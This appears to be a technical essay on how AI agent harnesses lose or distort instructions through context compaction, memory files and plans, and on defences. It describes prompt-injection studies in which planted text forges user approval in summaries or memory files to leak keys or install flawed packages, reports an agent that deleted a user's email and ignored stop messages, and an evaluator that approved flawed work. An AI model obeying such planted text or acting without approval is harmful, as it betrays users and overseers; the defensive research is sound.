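A harness that drops the oldest text will eventually drop an injected instruction, unless the agent has repeated it. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes injected text that makes the agent copy it forward at every step, so a copy remains after the original is dropped. If the harness uses compaction, which replaces old text with a summary, the summary can also carry the instruction forward. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), compaction prompts typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

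In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested nine open-source coding harnesses by having the agent read a document that falsely stated that the user had given approval. Five (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) turn the conversation into one text before summarising it. Only labels within that text show who wrote each message, and a document can imitate them. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) store the author of each message in a separate field.

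In the first group, the summary recorded the approval as the user's own in 72 of 75 runs, with rates between 87% and 100% for each harness. In the second group, this happened in none of the 60 runs. The planted text often survived there too, but the summary attributed it to a document.

A further test limits what this result means for recitation. When the planted text did not imitate a label, pi's summaries attributed it to the user only 6% of the time, compared with 87% when it did. The models mostly kept track of who had written what when the harness gave them accurate information, so summarising alone rarely led them to misattribute outside text to the user.

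Once the false approval was in a summary, further summarising did not remove it. Dabirsiaghi compacted 18 conversations five times in a row with pi's prompt, and after each round 67% of the summaries attributed the planted text to the user. Genuine rules survived compaction much less well in the experiments by Salle and colleagues, but their agents did new work between compactions. Planted text might therefore also fade faster in a real run.

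Agents also acted on what the summaries contained. In one test, the task required editing a particular file. With no instruction about the file, 6% of the agents' plans avoided it. That rose to 98% when the user had placed the file off limits, and to 92% when planted text had done so.

A more realistic test used the complete pi program. The agent examined a setup script from a web page and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the script in 3 of 6 sessions, compared with none of 5 control sessions in which the page lacked the planted line. In one of those three sessions, the summary kept the agent's security concerns about the script but falsely added that the user had now approved it.

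An agent's own record of a problem can also help protect the agent. In staged tests with two models, the conversation included a careful inspection of the script, and 34 of 40 summaries kept a record of that inspection. The agents ran the script in only one of the 40 attempts, even though most summaries repeated the claim of user approval when the document contained one. Notes that record why an agent refused something may be more useful than notes that record only what remains to be done.

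### Memory files and later sessions

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) placed malicious instructions in the files that coding agents read at the start of a session or consult as they work. They tested two models in Claude Code (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and two in Codex (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5). An agent that followed one of the three instructions would expose a secret key, install a software package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card, depending on the instruction.

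Each run had three sessions. The first and third gave the agent a task that could trigger the planted instruction, and the second gave it an unrelated task. The table shows how often the agent carried out the instruction in the first and third sessions, then how often the instruction was still in the files at the end. Each figure comes from ten runs.

| Model | Expose a key | Install a flawed package | Recommend a credit card |
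|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60% → 100%, still there 100% | 80% → 10%, still there 100% | 10% → 0%, still there 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0%, still there 100% | 70% → 90%, still there 100% | 0% → 0%, still there 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% → 0%, still there 0% | 0% → 0%, still there 100% | 40% → 20%, still there 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0%, still there 20% | 80% → 10%, still there 100% | 100% → 90%, still there 100% |

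Opus never exposed the key, but it also never removed the instruction, so a user who switched to a cheaper model for the next session would pass the instruction on to it. Haiku became more likely to expose the key because it found its own code from the first session and treated it as a precedent. Earlier experiments pointed to the same kind of imitation as a possible cause of goal drift. The drop from 80% to 10% for the flawed package occurred because the agents found the package already installed, not because they were more cautious.

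GPT-5.2 did not install the package, but it reworded the instruction and moved it to AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. Someone who later read that file would have no reason to doubt that the line came from the project's owner.

Ten runs give only rough estimates. An agent with a true failure rate of 26% would still get through ten runs without a failure about one time in twenty. The files contained standing rules and preferences rather than a list of current tasks. The researchers planted the text themselves, and in early trials they found it hard to make an agent overwrite its memory files with text from outside.

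In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how an instruction in a document can carry over into a later session. They tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first session, the agent read a document containing an unauthorised rule, such as which payee to name in an expense summary. The researchers then removed the document and started a new session with an ordinary task.

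The agents saved the rule in 75% to 92% of attempts, depending on the agent and model. When they had saved it, they followed it in the new session 59% to 76% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each agent and model gives an overall success rate of 49% to 63%.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary web page, because the researchers tested a case where the user trusts a malicious document. The user's request in the first session told the agent to adopt the document's working rules, and the researchers prompted the agent once more if it had not saved them.

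Another of their experiments used a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and showed it a shopping page only once. When the page's text included a planted preference, the agent saved it in 60% of runs. In a new session, the agent ranked the favoured product first in 42.5% of all runs, compared with 2.5% after a clean page.

Planted rules also lost their effect slowly. In a further test with Claude Code, agents that had saved a rule followed it 70% of the time with GPT-5 and 62.5% with Gemini when the next session began immediately. After four unrelated sessions, the rates were 60% and 50%.

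### Keeping untrusted text out

One defence is to keep web content out of the plan file. The planning-with-files software automatically repeats the plan, but an agent can store search results in a separate findings file. This works only if the agent puts web content in the right file and doesn't later turn a finding into a plan item.

*PlanGuard* (2026) applies the separation more strictly. Its planner produces a reference plan from the user's instruction alone, so text on a web page cannot change that plan. The system compares the agent's actions with the reference plan.

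Fixing a plan in advance is difficult because many requests depend on what the agent will read. If a user asks an agent to pay the bills in an email, nobody can write the full plan before opening the email. *Trident* (2026) notes that only 20 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a common test of injection defences, depend on data in this way. A system that fixes its plan in advance can therefore score well on such tests without replanning. *Trident* introduces 45 tasks that all require reading untrusted content, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on that content.

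*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a harness can block certain leaks caused by injected instructions if it permanently removes exploitable tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The proof does not cover an untrusted planner, so it may not apply when a plan file already contains text planted in an earlier session.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) includes a simpler rule that lets the agent save something to memory only when the user asks for it in their own typed message. This suits an assistant that occasionally remembers a preference, but it would not suit a to-do list, which an agent updates dozens of times without being asked. The rule would also have allowed many of the saves in *MemHarmBench*, where the user asked the agent to adopt the document's rules.

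### Recording where each line came from

If each item in a plan included its source, the agent or the user could treat "the user asked for this" differently from "a tutorial recommends this". Ordinary logs do not record where instructions or data came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent opening a web page and later sending an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. To-do tools also lack this information. For example, Gemini CLI's `write_todos` has no field for an item's source.

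An agent could record the source of an entry itself, but it might make mistakes or be misled by planted text. The harness is better placed to do this because it has a record of which messages came from the user. Dabirsiaghi used that record to check summaries after the model had written them. If a claim attributed to the user resembled untrusted text more closely than anything the user had written, the software relabelled the claim as unattributed.

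At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the false attributions and relabelled 2% of legitimate claims. A stricter version that required an exact match with the user's words caught nearly all the false attributions, but also relabelled at least 72% of the legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. It would have the same problem with a to-do list in the agent's own words. An instruction in the prompt to ignore injected text stopped only about 13% of the false attributions with a Claude model and 25% with a GPT model.

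A correct source label would not be enough in every case, because an item such as "export the table in the format from the tutorial" combines the user's request with outside advice, and the agent needs both.

### Treating notes as data

The next version of this idea is to tell the model that the notes it re-reads are information, not instructions. By May 2026, the planning-with-files add-on had put markers around the plan, and Gen Agent Trust Hub's *planning-with-files-zht* (2026) rated one edition of the add-on medium risk. Markers show where the file begins and ends, but the model still reads everything between them.

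Patlan and colleagues did not put markers around the plan itself, so their results do not show how well this would work. An agent that treated its plan purely as data would also gain little from re-reading it, because a plan is meant to guide what the agent does next. Fan and colleagues, for example, told their agents to use the list "to stay on track". A more workable rule is that notes can report what the agent has done and found, while permission to do something new has to come from the user.

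### Reviewing changes and locking the plan

A person can catch a planted item much more reliably by reading each change to the plan than by looking only at the finished work. In *MemHarmBench*, the agent followed the planted rule, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour in 56% of the sessions that began with a saved rule from a document, averaged across the four combinations of agent and model. The user would have received a complete expense summary with the wrong payee.

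Reviewing every change is tedious, however, and most people would find an item about a title row reasonable. A second model can help review them, but only if the harness acts on its warnings. In Wang's experiment, the agents' own safety checks often flagged planted steps, but the software continued anyway. When a warning stopped the run, the attacks' success rate fell from 48.3% to 10.8%.

A user can review a plan once and detect later changes with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one letter is edited. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github OthmanAdi/planning-with-files v2.37.0*, the project added an optional lock of this kind because the model still read the text between the markers. The user runs a command that calculates and stores the plan's SHA-256 hash. The software recalculates the hash whenever the user sends a message and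 before the agent uses a tool. If the two hashes differ, the software warns the agent that someone has tampered with the plan and keeps the plan out of the context.

Checking the plan against a stored hash would stop the attack that Patlan and colleagues tested, in which someone edits a stored plan, unless the attacker can also replace the hash. The project stores the hash in the same folder as the plan, so a program that can change one may be able to change the other.

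The lock also covers only the plan file. Agent Trust Hub rated a version with the lock as safe, but noted that the software also inserts the progress file into the context and that search results saved in the findings file could bring in malicious instructions.

A matching hash also does not mean that the plan is sound. If the agent copied the tutorial's request into its plan before the user locked the plan, the hash would match at every check, and the software would keep showing the agent an item that the user never wanted. The software would also preserve a plan that left out the rule about email addresses.

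Locking also interferes with ordinary updates. The add-on's description, *planning with files*, lists a script that checks whether every phase in the plan is complete, so the agent has to change the file as it works. Each change breaks the match until someone locks the plan again, and a user who relocks it twenty times a day will probably stop reading the changes. It would be more practical to lock only the goals and constraints, before the agent opens anything from outside, and to keep the status of each step in another file.

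## Keeping the user's original instruction beside the agent's plan

A harness can store the user's original instruction word for word, prevent the agent from editing it, and show it to the model next to the plan. The agent still writes and revises its own to-do list, but a model or a person checks that list against the instruction. This check can find requirements that the agent never wrote down, which locking the agent's plan would not preserve.

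### An agent that lost its instruction

The best-known case of an agent losing an instruction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to her email. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction. By her account, the agent then lost the instruction and began deleting emails. She sent it three messages in about two minutes telling it to stop, then ran to the computer.

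Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she gave her instruction. Once her instruction was gone from the context, what remained may have looked like the record of an agent clearing out mailboxes.

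The ignored stop messages show the risk of relying on text alone. If the model read them and carried on, a stored copy of the earlier instruction might not have stopped it either. If the harness held them back until the agent had finished its commands, the model had no chance to obey. A harness that blocked every deletion without a recorded approval would have worked in both cases.

### What a separate copy preserves

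Yue's case prompted Wang and colleagues to run their inbox experiment on unauthorised deletions after compaction. Their larger tests also measured a remedy. In these tests, they put one of 15 constraints in the first user message of a context of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the context, and asked a model a question with two possible answers, only one of which respected the constraint. To test the remedy, they had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a list of the constraints it found, and the harness added this list after the summary.

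| Type of session | Constraint kept in the summary | Constraint kept in the list | Obeyed with summary only | Obeyed with list added | Obeyed with exact constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The last column approximates the effect of repeating the user's exact words late in the context, because the researchers placed the constraint directly before the question. With only the summary, the model did little better than chance. With the exact words, it chose correctly 94% to 98% of the time, so it still broke a constraint it had just read in up to 6% of cases. Real work is harder than a two-way choice, and repeating the rule in the inbox experiment did not prevent every deletion.

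Better prompts helped much less. When Wang and colleagues asked the summarising model specifically for constraints, it still kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat sessions. Users could also introduce a rule as "an important constraint", which raised the share of rules kept from 24% to 38% in one set of tests.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) generalizes from results like these, suggesting that constraints disappear because compaction rewrites the context, not because it shortens it. Its evidence includes an experiment in which a harness that replaced old tool output with placeholders fixed as many bugs as one that wrote summaries. But as Salle and colleagues point out, both harnesses kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose its rules. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that rewrote nothing and kept only the last five turns, and it lost every constraint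 in the first message. Whether constraints survive depends on whether the user's message stays in the context, which a harness can guarantee without the model's help.

### Placing the copy and deciding what prevails

Keeping the copy of the user's instruction at the start of the context takes the least computation, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation until the next compaction, after which the harness puts the copy back. Placing it at the end is probably more effective. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on misplaced maths problems, an exact copy late in the context restored most of the lost accuracy. If late text has more influence, the user's request should come after the agent's to-do list. The harness should also delete the previous late copy whenever it adds a new one, so that copies don't accumulate.

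Leaving the instruction in a file that the agent may not open is a weaker arrangement. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model's task scores rose by more than chance could explain, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a benchmark of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not report whether the file helped agents keep to their rules, which it could do only if the agent opened it.

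The timing of reminders hardly affects total token use when the request is short. Repeating a 60-token request at each of 50 steps adds only 3,000 tokens. A 5,000-word specification is too long to repeat that often, so the harness could keep the full text at the start of the context and repeat only the constraints at the end. Sensible times to repeat them are after compaction, when the agent rewrites its list, before an action it cannot undo, and before it reports success. The LivePlan experiments give this some support, since well-timed advice did better than advice every five steps.

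The agent needs to be free to change its plan, its notes and the status of each task. It should be able to propose changes to the user's original request but not make them. Telling the model to leave a file alone doesn't enforce this, because an agent that runs shell commands can overwrite any file it has permission to write. The copy of the request is safer in storage that the agent's tools cannot reach.

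The harness also needs a rule for conflicts. A sensible one puts the operator's rules first, then the user's request with any approved changes, then the plan, then the agent's notes. A user who approves a five-step plan has accepted those steps, but has not agreed to drop a constraint that the plan fails to mention. If the plan openly contradicts the request, the agent should ask the user.

### The export request at step 60

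Suppose the agent building the export button compacted its context at step 40 and is now at step 60. If a copy of the request were placed late in the context, the model would read the following, in this order:

| Part of the context | Text | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | How to use the tools, and which text prevails in a conflict | Developer |
| Summary of steps 1 to 40 | "Adding an export button to the reports page with existing libraries." | Agent, at the next compaction |
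| Steps 41 to 59 | Source code, commands and test output | Nobody, until the next compaction |
| To-do list | 1. Read the reports page code. 2. Choose an existing library. 3. Write the export function without changing the database. 4. Add the button. 5. Run the tests. | Agent |
| Original request, 3 March, 9:14 | "Add a button that exports the table on the reports page as a spreadsheet. Install no new libraries. Leave the database structure unchanged. Keep customers' email addresses out of the exported file." | Nobody |
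| Check | "Quote each requirement in the request and name the to-do item that covers it." | Developer |

The agent can match the button to items 3 and 4, the libraries to item 2 and the database to item 3. No item covers the sentence about email addresses, so the agent has to add one, such as "leave out the email column". The agent could much more easily give a careless yes to a vaguer question, such as whether the plan satisfies the request.

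The agent might skip the same sentence again when it lists the requirements. Ordinary software can catch this, but only if the agent quotes the instruction rather than paraphrasing it, so that the quotations can be compared with the exact text stored in the harness. If a sentence is missing, the software can ask the agent again.

An agent can include a requirement in its plan and still not meet it. Before the agent finishes, the harness could also search an exported file for anything that looks like an email address, which would catch the leak even if every earlier check had missed it.

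### OneDayAgent

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working harness with much of this design. The harness handles everyday jobs, such as researching a topic on the web and then editing a slide deck. The model divides the job into at most six subtasks, and the harness includes the user's full request, unchanged, in every subtask prompt. When the context fills up, the harness summarises older steps but keeps the request and the last three rounds of work as they were. At the end, a verifier compares the finished files with the request, and a repair stage fixes the faults the verifier finds.

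The wording of the prompts limits how useful the copy of the user's request is. The subtask prompt labels the request "for reference only" and tells the agent to complete only the current subtask. If the planning step left a requirement out of the subtask's description, the agent could notice the omission but would have little reason to correct it.

The verifier judges the result against the user's request, but its prompt instructs it to fail a job only for serious faults, such as an empty file, clearly wrong content or a critical requirement with no output. A spreadsheet with an extra column of email addresses still contains everything the user asked for. The verifier might fail it as clearly wrong, but the prompt does not include an instruction to check for things the user prohibited.

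Zheng and colleagues ran the system without the subtasks, without the verifier, and without both on the 104 tasks of AgentIF-OneDay, a benchmark that scores each result from 0 to 1.

| Version | Average score | Perfect scores | Zero scores | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 52 | 9 | 27.6 minutes |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 54 | 3 | 38.1 minutes |
| Verifier only | 0.804 | 51 | 2 | 29.7 minutes |
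| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 5 | 53.6 minutes |

All four versions kept the memory system that preserves the user's request, so none of them removed the stored request on its own. The verifier added 3.3 points and took two extra minutes, but this is weaker evidence for checking work against the user's words than it looks. A verifier can improve a result only by sending it for repair, which happened on 3.9% of tasks, or about four. The number of zero scores fell by seven, from nine to two, so at least three of those changes must have another cause, most likely chance.

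In the full version, 95 of the 104 jobs passed the verifier at the first attempt. Only 58 jobs earned a perfect score from the benchmark's judge, so the verifier passed at least 37 that fell short. Of the nine it rejected, six passed after repair. One of these had an easily noticed fault, a missing slide deck caused by a failed editing subtask.

Thirty-five tasks ran long enough to trigger compression, and the number of compressions had almost no relationship with the score. This is consistent with the idea that keeping the user's request protects the score, but confirming it would require showing that a version that discarded the request scored worse.

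### Lists and goals that the agent cannot reword

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) limits how agents can edit the feature list that the initializer agent writes for later sessions. According to the summary in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the list has more than 200 entries, and the coding agent may change only the field that records whether a feature passes. A second summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, reproduces part of an entry, which describes a button that opens a new conversation and lists the steps for testing it. All entries start as not passing.

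This restriction stops later sessions from making the job easier by deleting features. But the list is in the first agent's words, so the restriction protects that agent's restatement of the goal. If that agent overlooked the rule about email addresses, every later session would inherit a list without it and could not add it. Copying the user's message into the same file would fix this and add only a few dozen tokens. The format is also better suited to things to build than to things to avoid, although an entry such as "open an exported file and confirm that it has no email addresses" would work.

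Newer tools store a goal that the user types. Codex uses the text after the `/goal` command as both the starting prompt and the test of completion, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026), an unofficial analysis, reports that the harness keeps the goal in a database. The model can create a goal, read it and mark it complete, but has no tool for rewording it. When Codex continues the work automatically, it includes the stored goal in the new prompt.

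However, the model can write the stored goal if the user asks it to, and OpenAI suggests having Codex draft one when the goal is hard to define. A draft that left out a constraint would be as permanent as the user's own words.

In Codex, the model doing the work also decides when it is complete, while Claude Code gives that decision to a second, small and fast model. According to Anthropic, this second model reads the goal and the conversation after each turn and judges whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, the second model's reason guides the next turn. The goal can be up to 4,000 characters, and Anthropic recommends including anything that must not change along the way.

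This judge cannot open files or run commands. If the conversation shows the export tests passing, the judge cannot detect a column of email addresses in the file. A user could work around this by writing a goal that requires the agent to show evidence, such as the first rows of the exported file. The judge in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent with a similar command, has even less information. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, it checks the goal against the agent's last response, so it will probably miss any problem that response leaves out.

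### A second agent with the power to reject work

An evaluator that uses the finished product can find much more. The Anthropic engineer who built a planner for long coding jobs also added an evaluator, which operated each app in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, the evaluator and the coding agent agreed on the criteria for completing it. One stage had 27. If any of the evaluator's scores fell below a threshold, the stage failed and the coding agent received a list of faults.

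At first the evaluator found genuine problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer revised its prompt several times before he found its judgements reasonable. He still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a coding agent critical of its own work. For the retro game maker, the complete system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but its game responded to the controls, while the single agent's did not. With Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the evaluator back to one check at the end, and concluded that it was worth paying for only on tasks the model could not do reliably alone.

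The evaluator mainly checked the work against the planner's specification and the criteria it had agreed with the coding agent. If the planner misread the user, all three agents could agree with each other and still work on the wrong thing. A second agent can check the restated goal only if it reads the original request. A reviewer of the export button who received just the to-do list would confirm that all five items were complete, but one who received the request and an exported file could notice the email addresses.

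The small model that Wang and colleagues used to collect constraints has this independence because it never reads the working agent's messages. It is also fast, taking at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token context. But it can't intervene, so a harness would have to pair its list of constraints with a reviewer or with software that blocks particular actions. In Yue's case, such software would have blocked the agent from deleting email without approval.

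### When the request is vague or a model seems not to need it

Many requests contain too little detail for an agent to work from. The Anthropic engineer kept his planner even with Opus 4.6, because without it the coding agent started building straight from the one-sentence prompt and produced an app with fewer features. A verbatim copy of that prompt would not have supplied the missing detail, so the agent needs a plan or specification as well.

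The original sentence is still useful for judging what the plan has added. The specification for the game maker included an AI level designer and shareable links, neither of which was in the prompt. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious and to look for uses of AI, but a user who had not given those instructions would want to see which features came from the request and which from the agent.

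The stored copy of the instruction is still worth keeping with better models, even though they have apparently made some to-do lists unnecessary. They write better summaries, and larger context windows postpone compaction, but no model can follow a sentence that has disappeared from its context. *Context Compaction Theory* treats it as a basic property of compaction that discarded text does not reach the model again in that session. The copy is so small that even a rare loss would justify keeping it.

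### A dated record of changes

A harder problem is that users change their minds. Suppose the user tells the export agent at 11:40 to leave out phone numbers too, and at 14:15 allows it to add an index to the database. A harness that kept repeating the user's 9:14 request would entrench the original wording and pull the agent back towards instructions that the user had replaced.

Current goal tools seem to have this weakness. OpenAI tells users that they can adjust constraints with follow-up messages while a goal is running, but according to patleeman, the model cannot reword the stored goal. Unless the user also edits the goal, the correction exists only in the conversation. Compaction may then remove the correction, while the old goal is repeated with each automatic continuation.

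A dated record of amendments would keep the original request intact and show what has changed since.

| Time | User's words | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 9:14 | The original request | None |
| 11:40 | "Leave out phone numbers as well." | Adds a constraint |
| 14:15 | "Yes, you can add that index." | Allows one exception to "leave the database structure unchanged" |

The harness would copy the middle column from the user's messages. The agent could draft the last column, but it would take effect only once the user confirmed it. Since documents can contain false claims of approval, the harness would have to verify the confirmation using its record of who sent each message, not the text.

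The last column matters because a plain list of messages can mislead the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts were reversed. Systems that revoked the contradicted entries stayed accurate. Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it, but their small model only adds to its list. A harness should therefore show the agent the current terms and keep the old ones in a history for the user.

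The same paper describes a related failure: a memory system keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In the export example, "you can add that index" could easily become "database changes are allowed" in the agent's notes. Naming the exception and the person who approved it makes this change less likely.

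Codex gives each replacement goal a new ID, and its harness ignores late updates that still carry the old one. A plan could likewise record which version of the request it was based on. After the 11:40 message, the harness would detect that the to-do list was based on the 9:14 version and repeat the check before letting the agent continue.

Keeping the record of the instruction accurate takes some effort from the user. Not every message amends the instruction, and if the harness asked for confirmation each time, users would soon approve out of habit. If a model picks out the amendments instead, it will miss some. The model Wang and colleagues used missed between 5% and 10% of constraints, and their tests did not include users changing their minds.

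### The right words and the wrong reading

An agent can keep a verbatim copy of the user's request and still misunderstand it. On the reports page, for example, staff may have typed customers' email addresses into a notes column. An agent that removes only the "email" column could believe it has done what the user asked, and rereading the request would not help it notice the mistake.

A copy of the user's instruction lets a later reader reconsider the agent's interpretation. If the agent had kept only its own item, "leave out the email column", a later session or a reviewer who had only the list would have no reason to look at the notes. The user referred to addresses rather than a column, so a fresh reader might think of other places where addresses could appear. That reader should preferably be a person or a different model, because the same model is likely to repeat its first interpretation.

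The agent could also ask about the notes column before it writes any code. The user's answer would then be the first amendment in the record.
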